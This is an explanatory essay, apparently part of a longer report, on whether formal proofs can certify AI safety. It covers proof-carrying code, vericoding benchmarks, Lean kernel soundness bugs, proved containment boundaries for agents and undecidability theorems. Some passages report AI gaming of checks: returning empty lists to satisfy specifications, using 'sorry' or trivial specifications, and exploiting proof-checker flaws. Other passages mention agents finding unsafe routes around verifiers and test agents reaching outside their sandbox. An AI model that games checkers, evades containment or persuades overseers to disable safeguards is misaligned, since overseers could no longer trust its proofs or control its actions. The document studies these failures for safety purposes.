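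The main difficulty they identified is that small errors without any pattern add up. Suppose a network has 100 parts and each departs from its description by at most 0.01. In practice most of these errors might cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, where all the errors point the same way and the total is 1. If the right answer leads the next best by 0.5, the proof fails even though the model nearly always gives the right answer. Frontier models have far more parts, and nobody knows how to describe most of them.

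*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers a larger network. It certifies that GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, would predict the same next token if the numbers representing its input changed very slightly. The certificates depend on a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 percent of the samples at one size of change, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40 percent, and a search for errors found none in 150 tests on GPT-2. This is useful evidence but not a proof, because somebody chose the factor based on clean test results.

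Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but today's leading models are probably not much smaller. A trillion parameters is about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 has, 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 77 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Computers and verifiers will get faster, and in some cases a proof about a large model may need only a small part of it. But even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would need a property to prove, and proving that the next token stays the same is far from proving that nobody gets hurt.

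Bak and Tran's method suggests that the number of parameters may not be the real obstacle to verification. It runs the network without looking inside, so it works for a network of any size. It would even work for a superhuman network that could only choose among five advisories based on a few rounded inputs, because the verifier would check every answer the network could give. The method is limited by the number of possible inputs. If each input can take ten values, seven inputs have ten million combinations and a hundred have 10¹⁰⁰. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an eight-token message has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible versions.

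Bak and Tran compare their rounded system to a large lookup table. A superintelligence could help design such a table, and people could then verify the table and leave the superintelligence out of the aircraft. But if people want the superintelligence to answer questions in ordinary language, no table of its answers could be complete.

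## Programs and AI agents that must carry a proof

The method that works for a lookup table can also work for programs. An AI writes a program along with a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and anyone who wants to run it checks the proof first. The computer scientist George Necula proposed this for human programmers in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code.

### Checking without trusting the author

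Necula was thinking of computers that have to run code from strangers, such as a filter that picks out certain network packets inside the operating system. Suppose the computer's owner publishes the rule that a filter may read only the bytes of the current packet. A packet has n bytes, numbered from 0. A stranger sends a filter with these two steps:

- If n is 20 or less, stop.
- Read byte 12.

The checker goes through the code, and at every read it writes down what must be true for that read to obey the rule. Here the statement is:

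for every n, if n > 20, then 0 ≤ 12 < n.

The stranger has to prove this statement. If the stranger leaves out the first step, the statement becomes "for every n, 0 ≤ 12 < n". That is false for a packet of five bytes, so no proof of it exists.

The checker derives the statement to be proved from the code, so the stranger can't get a program accepted by proving something irrelevant. If somebody alters the program on the way, the old proof normally stops matching it, and if it still matches, the altered program obeys the rule too. For a program with loops, the stranger has to supply invariants, like the 95 cm for the water tank, and the checker only has to confirm them.

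The result of the check is the same whether the program's producer is honest, malicious or far cleverer than the owner, so the method suits a superhuman producer. The producer does the hard work of finding the program and the proof, and people need to trust only a checker small enough to read. The method also avoids the mathematical limits on judging arbitrary code, because the checker rejects any program that lacks a valid proof. A hostile producer can still choose which acceptable program to send, so the rule has to exclude everything people would regret running.

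In his 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple wanted AI models to be required to write code that "carries a proof verified by a trusted kernel". He expected this requirement to be harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, which are now often connected over the internet.

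*Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) applies the idea to bug reports. Language models find real bugs but also raise many false alarms, so the researchers require each report to include a machine-checked proof that the bug is real. In their tests, an AI agent certified planted bugs for less than a dollar each on average. They also report two previously unknown bugs in a library for the programming language OCaml.

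### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a customer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers. With out₁ to outₘ for the program's output, the customer writes this specification:

out₁ ≤ out₂ ≤ … ≤ outₘ

The AI sends a program that returns an empty list for every input. The proof takes one line, since an empty list has no entries in the wrong order, and the checker correctly accepts the proof.

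The customer adds that the output must be as long as the input, and the AI sends a program that returns a list of zeros. The customer then requires every number to occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. Now only the sorted list satisfies the specification, but the program could still find it by trying every possible order. For 20 numbers, that is up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts, or about 77 years at a billion attempts per second. *P$^{3}$* (2026) reports that agents writing verified code sometimes produce exponential-time programs when a benchmark sets no limit on running time.

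If an AI's training rewarded it for every proof the checker accepts, it would learn to send the program that is easiest to prove, even if it had no bad intentions.

Experts overlook such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

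### What current models can prove

Most of the helicopter's software had no proofs because proofs take so much work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, measured how much of that work language models could take over. They collected 12,504 specifications in three verified programming languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the programmer usually has to write out more of the proof.

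The researchers gave each model a specification with gaps where the program and proof should go. On most tasks, the model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. A script looked for cheating, such as using the Lean command "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or replacing the specification with one that is trivially true. Together, the nine models solved 82 percent of the Dafny tasks, 44 percent of the Verus tasks and 27 percent of the Lean tasks, counting each task that at least one of them solved. The best single model for each language solved 68, 31 and 18 percent, respectively.

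Scores in Lean have risen quickly since then. VERINA is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an early result for OpenAI's o3, which wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks but rarely proved it correct. *P$^{3}$* gives results for two later models, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) introduces the system listed in the last row.

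| Model and method | VERINA tasks solved with a proof |
|---|---|
| o3 | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Lean tools | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, planning program and proof together | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, planning program and proof together | 74.6% |
| A frontier model in the EasyProver system | 100%, counting refutations |

The last result is not quite comparable with the others, because a task also counts as resolved if the system proves the claim false. EasyProver also resolved 597 of 600 verification conditions, which are statements derived from code, like the one about byte 12. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested AI agents without special tools on 100 of the 500 tasks in another benchmark, VeriSoftBench, and they solved between 93 and 100.

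Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (2026) consists of 43 multi-module software projects. The strongest configuration fully solved 27 of them when it had to write both the code and the proofs, and 10 projects were not solved by any configuration. The paper found that the models had more trouble organising a large project than writing individual proofs.

Some of the benchmark problems may have appeared in the models' training data, and 43 projects is a small sample. Still, producing proofs will probably not be the main obstacle for much longer.

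### Errors in the checker

Lean checks every finished proof with a small program called its kernel, which is meant to keep bugs elsewhere in Lean from making it accept a false theorem. The worst failure would be for the kernel to accept a proof of False, a statement that can never be true. Every statement follows logically from False, so a user could then "prove" any theorem, including that a dangerous program is safe.

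Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed several such bugs. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect the procedure Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

A few days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes on an online forum in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but Lean's developers warn that a single proof can exploit this bug together with an unrelated one in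 nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated.

In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted a bogus proof that exploited one of them. Another was a memory error rather than a logical one. Lean counts how many places in memory refer to each object, and a proof could push that count past the largest number that fits in 32 bits. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could corrupt the kernel's data and make it accept a proof of False.

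Other bugs were outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting an implausibly short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, because of a flaw in a function that cuts pieces out of text. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random tests on a verified file-compression program exposed a memory error in the supporting code that compiled Lean programs run on. As with the verified distributed systems, the fault was in a part that the proof assumed was correct.

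Almost none of this matters to a mathematician checking her own work. According to the Lean project, the three September bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, which a superintelligence would be. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet prompted by the worry that AI companies will train models against Lean and that the models will learn to cheat it. Max, one of the bettors, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its reported bugs on purpose.

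*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) classifies safety claims as Π₁ statements, which say that something holds for every number, and provability claims as Σ₁ statements, which say that some number with a given property exists. Tests can refute the claim that a program never breaks a rule by finding a single counterexample, but they cannot establish it. Anyone can confirm that a claim has a proof once somebody produces the proof. But concluding that the program is safe also depends on the proof checker never accepting a false proof, which is another Π₁ statement.

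The paper's remedies are to recheck certificates with an independent program, prove the checker correct in a different system, or keep it small enough for people to check by hand. These seem like good answers, because the checker is small and doesn't change, so people can spend years examining it, with AI to help them, before they rely on it. It would still be wise to require every proof to pass several checkers that different teams have written in different languages, and to keep the AI from running any code on the machines that do the checking. Kumar's demonstration shows that even two checkers may not be enough.

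### Getting the specification right

As proofs become easier to produce and checkers improve, the specification becomes the main thing people have to trust. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successful solutions in their benchmark. In about 9 percent the specification was too weak, and in another 15 percent it was poorly translated from another language. So roughly a quarter of the sampled programs met a specification that did not express the original task.

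AI does not reliably notice such errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to write part of the theory of machine learning in Lean. Three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI. In each case, the agent kept leaving a gap in the proof and proposing more and more drastic ways to restructure it. A human found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, which is the specification gap for software. Even a simple request like "Remove the duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4" has one, because the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. He proposes that AI translate informal requests into specifications that a computer can check, and that researchers treat this as a problem in its own right.

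The specifications could range from a few examples of inputs and outputs, which anyone can read, to descriptions complete enough for software to generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen has done this for 20 standard network formats, turning the documents that define them into verified programs for reading them.

Lahiri sees checking the specifications as the central difficulty, because only the user knows what she meant. His partial solution is to test the specification before anyone writes a program. A good specification should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. For the sorting program, take the input 3, 1, 2. The first specification accepts the correct output 1, 2, 3. But of four wrong outputs, such as

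- 3, 1, 2
- 1, 2
- 1, 2, 2
- the empty list,

it rejects only the first, so it scores 25 percent. The final version rejects all four. The same kind of test exposed the flaw in the specification for common elements. The score depends on which wrong outputs the testers try, though, and Lahiri says these should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

He also describes TiCoder, a system that asks the user only about cases where possible programs disagree. If the user wants the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent.

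These methods work when the user recognises the right answer once she sees it, as she does with short lists. Lahiri acknowledges that the evidence comes mostly from small benchmark problems and that nobody has settled what a specification should look like for software such as a machine-learning system. If a superhuman AI writes the program, the user may not know which output is right, and the AI would also be choosing which questions to ask her.

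### A proved boundary around an AI agent

Unlike a sorting program, which runs once and returns an answer, an AI agent keeps acting. It reads files, uses other programs, and decides what to do next based on the results. Agents built on language models run inside a framework, which is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a property of the framework without assuming anything about the model. They compare this to a nuclear reactor whose control rods fall by gravity when operators lose control, whatever the cause.

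Suppose an agent may read files only in one folder, and at most 50 of them. The framework keeps a count k, which starts at 0. When the model outputs a request to read a file p, the framework checks whether p is in the folder and k is below 50. If so, it reads the file and adds 1 to k. If not, it does nothing. The invariant is that every file read so far was in the folder and that k is at most 50. It holds at the start, and both cases preserve it. The proof does not depend on how the model chose p, so it covers every possible request.

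The general theorem uses a policy, written Π(s, a, e, s′). Here s is the framework's state before a step, a is the action that the model requests, e is the resulting effect on the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. The theorem requires two things:

- A simplified model of the framework obeys its policy for every sequence of actions.
- Every step of the more detailed model matches a step of the simplified one, with a corresponding effect, and the policy carries over from one to the other.

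Then, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, every step of the more detailed model satisfies Π. The argument is a refinement proof like seL4's, with an arbitrary AI in place of arbitrary programs. Moon and Varshney checked it in Dafny, representing the AI as a procedure with no body, so the verifier has to allow for any action it could return. If the assumptions hold, the result applies to a superintelligence as well as to a weak model.

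They tried this on PocketFlow, a small open framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy limited the agent to reading files in its workspace, using approved tools and taking a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs. In half the runs, the model that stated the safety property could not see the framework's code, so that it would not just describe what the code already did.

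Each specification also had to pass three checks: Dafny could read it, a nearly empty version of the proof failed, and a version with a deliberate error failed. Across four runs on two small agents, everything passed, and Dafny confirmed each part of the proof in under three seconds. Moon and Varshney also sent permitted and forbidden actions to the finished Python program, which recorded only the permitted ones.

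However, one specification that passed every check left an effect unmonitored. The second agent had effects for which the researchers' template had no field. A model that could see the code left the template's field empty, so the safety rule was true because it had nothing to apply to, like the empty list that counted as sorted. Moon and Varshney conclude that their checks are necessary but not sufficient, and propose another one to catch this.

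The theorem also assumes that every effect the agent can have on the world goes through the verified interface. The proof covers a model of the framework, not the running Python code, the operating system, the hardware or timing. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend adding a sandbox, which confines the whole program from outside. They warn that production sandboxes have no proof either, and cite a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents in a test reached outside systems. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, which discusses that breach, adds that mathematicians do not face this gap between the model and the running system, because their theorems are not about a machine.

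How much the interface lets an agent do matters as much as the proof. An interface with four narrow actions gives a strong guarantee, but if one of the actions is "run any command", the proof guarantees little more than that the agent ran a command. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked detailed permissions for AI agents third in importance, six places above formal verification. The two are complementary, because a proof of this kind can only enforce permissions that somebody has written down.

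### Blocking unsafe steps

If a boundary stops every forbidden action, the agent may still fail to do its job safely. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents. They judge a system by its safe success rate:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly and without breaking a rule) ÷ (all tasks)

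In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a verifier blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues explain that the agents found other unsafe routes, and call this loss the verifier tax.

If an agent tries ten unsafe actions during a task and the verifier independently stops each with probability 0.94, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 percent. Even then, the agent still has to find a safe way to do the task.

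A proved boundary would raise the 94 percent to 100 for the rules it covers, but an agent that can only think of forbidden methods would then get nothing done. Its owner would be tempted to widen the interface until the agent could do its work. Rules about single actions also miss harms that build up. If the limit is £100 per payment, an agent can make a thousand payments of £100. Moon and Varshney's policy can refer to the state, so a designer who foresaw this problem could add a limit on the total.

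The survey also found problems before enforcement. On one benchmark, language models translated instructions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25 to 34 percent of the time. Monitoring agents as they run is the most mature approach, and in one study of household agents it cut unsafe actions by about 65 percent. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

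The evidence is thin. The verifier tax finding rests on one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty as "very low" for seven of their nine main claims. Better agents could easily raise the 5 percent to 30 percent, but blocking bad steps would still be different from completing a task safely.

### Advice to people

Moon and Varshney deliberately exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. A policy can limit the recipients, length and number of an agent's messages, but it cannot refer to what a message means or what the reader will do after reading it.

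That could matter a great deal, because AI is already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with laypeople, elite competitive debaters and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. In text conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more, almost twice as much. In a further study, the AI also got people to donate real money to charity.

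Persuading somebody to give to charity differs from persuading an engineer to disable a safety system, and people may be more careful about decisions at work. The canvassers might also have done better in person. But these were 2026 models, and a superintelligence would by definition significantly outperform all humans at persuasion. No theorem about the boundary would limit that, because the person who acts on the advice is outside the boundary.

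Proof-carrying code avoids the problem as long as the AI delivers only a program and a proof. Nobody has to read or believe an explanation, and persuasion has no effect on a proof checker. A hospital could run a dosing program written by a superintelligence if the checker confirmed that the program never exceeds the limits the doctors set. But if the doctors don't know the right limits for a new drug and ask the AI, it would answer with advice, and they couldn't use a proof checker to decide whether to follow it.

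## Theorems about what no checker can certify

Proof-writing AI has improved quickly, but some computer scientists argue that mathematics sets a limit no improvement can remove. If nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, a ban that can be lifted only with such a proof is permanent. Most of these arguments start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation.

### Rice's theorem

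Rice built on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. This question is called the halting problem.

Suppose somebody had such a program, called Halts. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program, uses Halts to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, Contrary would stop if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so Halts cannot exist.

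Rice extended this to every property that depends on what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Let "opening the safe" stand for anything a program must never do. Given any program p and input i, a programmer can write this program:

- Run p on i, cut off from the outside world.
- Open the safe.

It opens the safe exactly if p stops on i. A checker that was right about the safety of every program could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. For another property, the second step becomes "behave like b", where b has the property and a program that silently runs forever lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.)

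### Harm as an undecidable property

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), published in the peer-reviewed Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, applies this reasoning to AI. It defines a function Harm(R, D), which is true if running program R on input D harms humans. A perfect control program would run R only when Harm is false. Now take a program that runs an arbitrary program T and then calls HarmHumans(), which harms people. Harm is true for this program exactly if T stops, so a program that computed Harm could decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

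To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input and that its programming language includes HarmHumans(). They conclude that in the best case people will face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. But the only dangerous error is approving a harmful program. A checker that refuses every program never makes that error, though it is wrong about all the safe ones.

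In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected that engineers don't need to judge arbitrary programs. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a designer could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs and is easy to analyse. CSER conceded that a complex program's consequences may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

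*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the containment paper, gives a good example of the difference. It discusses busy beavers, the simple machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. In 2016 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the last of them, using the proof assistant Coq to check the result, even though no program can identify the busy beavers for every size.

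Alfonseca and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid the problem by using restricted programs, because people want a superintelligence to tackle problems such as epidemics and poverty, which requires a general programming language and information about the whole world. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, similarly holds that a general AI cannot be certified because it can run any program and modify itself.

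The ability to run any program does not by itself rule out a proof, though. If an interpreter runs every program it receives but has no instruction for opening the safe, nobody can predict everything it will compute, yet the proof that it never opens the safe takes one line. The theorem about seL4 likewise does not require predicting what the programs running on the kernel will do. HarmHumans() is the more important assumption, because an AI that talks to people has no single harmful instruction that a designer could leave out.

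### Rulebooks and the plans they omit

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a preprint from November, studies a gatekeeper that may search for evidence as long as it likes. An AI submits programs, called plans. A rulebook is checkable if every plan it covers has a certificate, and a checking program always finishes checking a certificate. He considers three requirements:

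- **Safety:** the plan never opens the safe.
- **Confidentiality:** the plan publishes the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives.
- **Response:** the plan eventually answers every request.

He proves that a checkable rulebook can cover exactly the unsafe plans, but none can cover exactly the safe ones. For confidentiality and response, no checkable rulebook can cover exactly the plans that comply or exactly those that don't.

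A record of a plan opening the safe can certify that the plan is unsafe. Suppose another rulebook could certify every safe plan and no unsafe ones. To find out whether a program p stops, one could run p while searching for a certificate that the plan "run p, then open the safe" is safe. Either p would stop or the certificate would turn up. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such rulebook can exist.

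One of his examples is a plan that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The plan is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved since it was proposed in 1742.

He also shows how to construct a safe plan that any given sound rulebook omits. The plan searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain such a certificate, since the certificate would make the plan unsafe. So the search never ends and the safe stays shut. In his tests, the omitted plan was only about 940 characters longer than the checker that could not certify it. A larger rulebook can cover that plan, but it will omit another.

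If plans have a time limit, the gatekeeper can check any plan by running it until the limit. But a checker that is always right needs nearly the whole time limit for some plans, because a plan can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

These results require a language that can express any computation, and plans that can contain a copy of the checker. Ordinary programs rarely cause the problem. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 percent were unsafe, and a 128-step test found all of them. A superintelligence would not write random programs, but it would gain little by writing a plan to defeat a sound gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper would never approve it.

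### An argument from complexity

The April preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) starts from the amount of information in a single case. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

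Hasan uses x to encode one interaction, consisting of the input, the AI's output and a rule. P(x) means that the output obeys the rule. He assumes that a fixed fraction of long strings obey their rules, which guarantees that some compliant cases are very complex. His theorem is that, for any sound proof system and all sufficiently large n, the system has no proof of

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose a formal system could prove that K(x) > n for some string x, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A short program could then go through all possible proofs, stop at the first that proves a statement of this form, and print its x. If the search routine takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits, because writing down n takes only 20. So K(x) is at most about 10,020, which contradicts the proof.

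The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The theorem rules out a proof that a case both complies and exceeds that complexity, and the complexity may be the only part that can't be proved. Suppose the rule is that a car's speed command never exceeds 30, and each case includes an hour of complicated camera footage. A checker can certify every compliant case by reading that one number, without proving that the footage is complex.

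He recommends attaching a proof to each case, which is a good idea. But if his conclusion were right, this remedy would fail in the same proof system, because the proofs he wants to attach are the ones that would be missing.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The other recent theorem has passed peer review. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, published in the proceedings of the 2026 FORC conference, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

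- **Accurate:** it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a human can provably solve a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. It uses a program G, whose input is a program P and a record T. G checks whether T is a genuine record of A judging that P always stops. If it isn't, G stops. If it is, G runs P on the input (P, T) and returns a different output from P's.

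If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly judged that P stops. If A judged that G always stops, someone could give G its own text and the record of that judgement. G would then have to produce an output different from its own output, which is impossible, so A never makes this judgement. People who trust A can easily conclude that G always stops, because their proof can assume that A is accurate.

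The proof depends on that premise and is worthless if their trust is misplaced. Engineers could add the premise to A, but the improved system would have its own version of G. The result also applies to whether a program enters a harmful state, and to systems that give probabilities. A system whose stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the truth must sometimes answer "don't know" about a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99.

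Panigrahy and Sharan point out that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. It could also count as a superintelligence despite failing on G, because the Statement's definition requires it to outperform humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

### A class of plans that a checker can judge perfectly

Designers can avoid the undecidable cases by restricting which plans they accept. Suppose every plan is a table with three states. The plan starts in state 1. In each state it either waits or opens the safe, then moves to a fixed next state.

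| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | 2 |
| 2 | Wait | 1 |
| 3 | Open the safe | 3 |

This plan alternates between states 1 and 2 forever, so it is safe. A checker only has to follow any plan for three steps, because by then the plan has either opened the safe or started to repeat itself. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because these tables cannot express every program.

There are 2³ × 3³ = 216 such plans, and the checker accepts exactly the 66 that are safe. A cruder checker, which rejects every table containing "open the safe", accepts only 27 of the safe plans, or 41 percent. With four states it accepts 256 of 1,064, or 24 percent. Pérez-Acle found a similar decline in a richer class of models, where a crude list admitted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 percent with five.

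Every real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle the perfect checker works for all of them. But 100 bits of memory already allow about 10³⁰ states, and going through them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. For larger systems, engineers need a shortcut such as an invariant, and a gate has to reject any plan for which nobody finds one.

### The capability a gate gives up

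When a checker refuses a safe program, the author can often rewrite it without losing what it can do. For the safety rule, the author replaces "open the safe" with "stop". The new plan is easy to certify, and if the original was safe, it never reached that instruction, so the two behave identically. This makes the Goldbach plan certifiable without a proof of the conjecture, and it also works for the omitted plans that search for their own certificates. Pérez-Acle's theorem doesn't cover such rewriting, since his gatekeeper must judge each plan as written.

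Rewriting also works for confidentiality. The author gives the plan a dummy memo instead of the secret one. If the plan already complied with the rule, it publishes the same report with either memo.

Enforcing the response rule with a sound checker puts some tasks beyond every certified program. Suppose the checker certifies only programs that always answer with a number. One can list all the certified programs and write a new one that, given the number n, runs the nth program on input n and adds 1 to its answer. The new program always answers, but it differs from the nth program on input n, so no certified program does the same job. Engineers can usually accept this, because they can set a deadline and return "no answer" when it passes. They lose only tasks for which nobody can set a workable deadline.

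The theorems therefore imply a fairly small loss of capability when the rule concerns a recognisable action. The practical losses are larger, because proofs take work and neural networks trained to be easy to verify are less accurate. When the rule concerns harm in general, the programmer has no specific instruction to replace. The programmer could remove every action that might lead to harm, including giving advice, but that would remove most of the reasons for building a superintelligence.

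### Systems that change after certification

A proof about one version of a system doesn't automatically cover the next. Whether it still holds after the system learns depends on which part of the system it covers. Moon and Varshney's theorem about an agent's framework holds for any model inside it, so the model can learn or rewrite itself as long as it cannot alter the framework. A proof about the numbers in an aircraft's neural network no longer applies once training changes those numbers.

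In the second case, a gate has to judge every update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, an October preprint, that no gate can always reach a decision and accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any gate that always decides, they construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. They also rule out a gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

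This argument again assumes that the gate must accept every safe update and reject every unsafe one. A gate that requires a proof will reject the self-referential update, which loses one improvement but keeps the gate reliable.

Many developers judge updates with a limited set of tests instead. Moser and colleagues show that even a gate that is perfectly reliable about the test score can accept updates that each lower real performance. For example, if each update gains one point on the test but loses ten skills the test doesn't cover, then after 20 updates the score is up 20 points and the system has lost 200 skills.

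A proof-based gate can prevent this kind of drift for the rule it enforces. Each new version needs a proof that it obeys the rule and leaves the gate in place. If the first version does both, every later version does too, by the same reasoning as for the water tank.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot prove that a stronger system is consistent either. An AI therefore cannot use its current checker alone to justify replacing it with a more powerful one. People would have to keep the old checker or decide to trust the new one on other grounds.

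For gates that sometimes make mistakes, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), another preprint, gives two conditions. With δₙ for the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ for the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe, they are:

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition keeps the total risk bounded, and the second lets improvement continue indefinitely. Any constant error rate, however small, fails the first condition because the risks add up, as they did for the grid model. A gate that starts with an error rate of one in 1,000 and halves it after every change keeps the total risk below 0.002, but a gate this strict may soon reject nearly all good changes too.

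A sound proof checker meets the first condition within its model, because its δ is always 0. Whether it meets the second depends on how many improvements come with a proof. If the rule limits which files an AI may read, a smarter model can run behind the same boundary without a new proof. If the rule limits the AI's effects on people, every update needs a new proof, and nobody knows how to write one even for the first version.

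## Who would accept a proof: aircraft certification and proposals for a ban

If a ban on superintelligence could be lifted only with a proof, someone would have to decide which proofs count. Aviation regulators have made such decisions for years, because engineers can use proofs instead of tests for part of the certification of an airliner's software. Their experience is the closest precedent for a government that has to judge a proof about a superintelligence.

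### How a proof can replace a test

Engineers who write airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA (ED-12C in Europe). They write high-level requirements for a program, such as "it never enters this error state", and then low-level requirements for each function. They have to show that the finished program meets all of them for both normal and abnormal inputs. Under the previous version of the standard, they did this mostly by testing. According to the 2011 slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, anyone who offered a proof instead had to persuade the regulator on their own, and users of the standard complained that there were no objective criteria for judging proofs.

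RTCA published the criteria in December 2011 in its *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, known as DO-333. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that testers have to measure which parts of the code their tests run, because code that no test reaches may mean that a test or requirement is missing or that the code has no purpose. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other checks.

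Suppose a function receives a command x for a control surface and must limit it to between −25 and 25 degrees. With y for the output, the requirement is:

- y = −25 if x < −25
- y = x if −25 ≤ x ≤ 25
- y = 25 if x > 25

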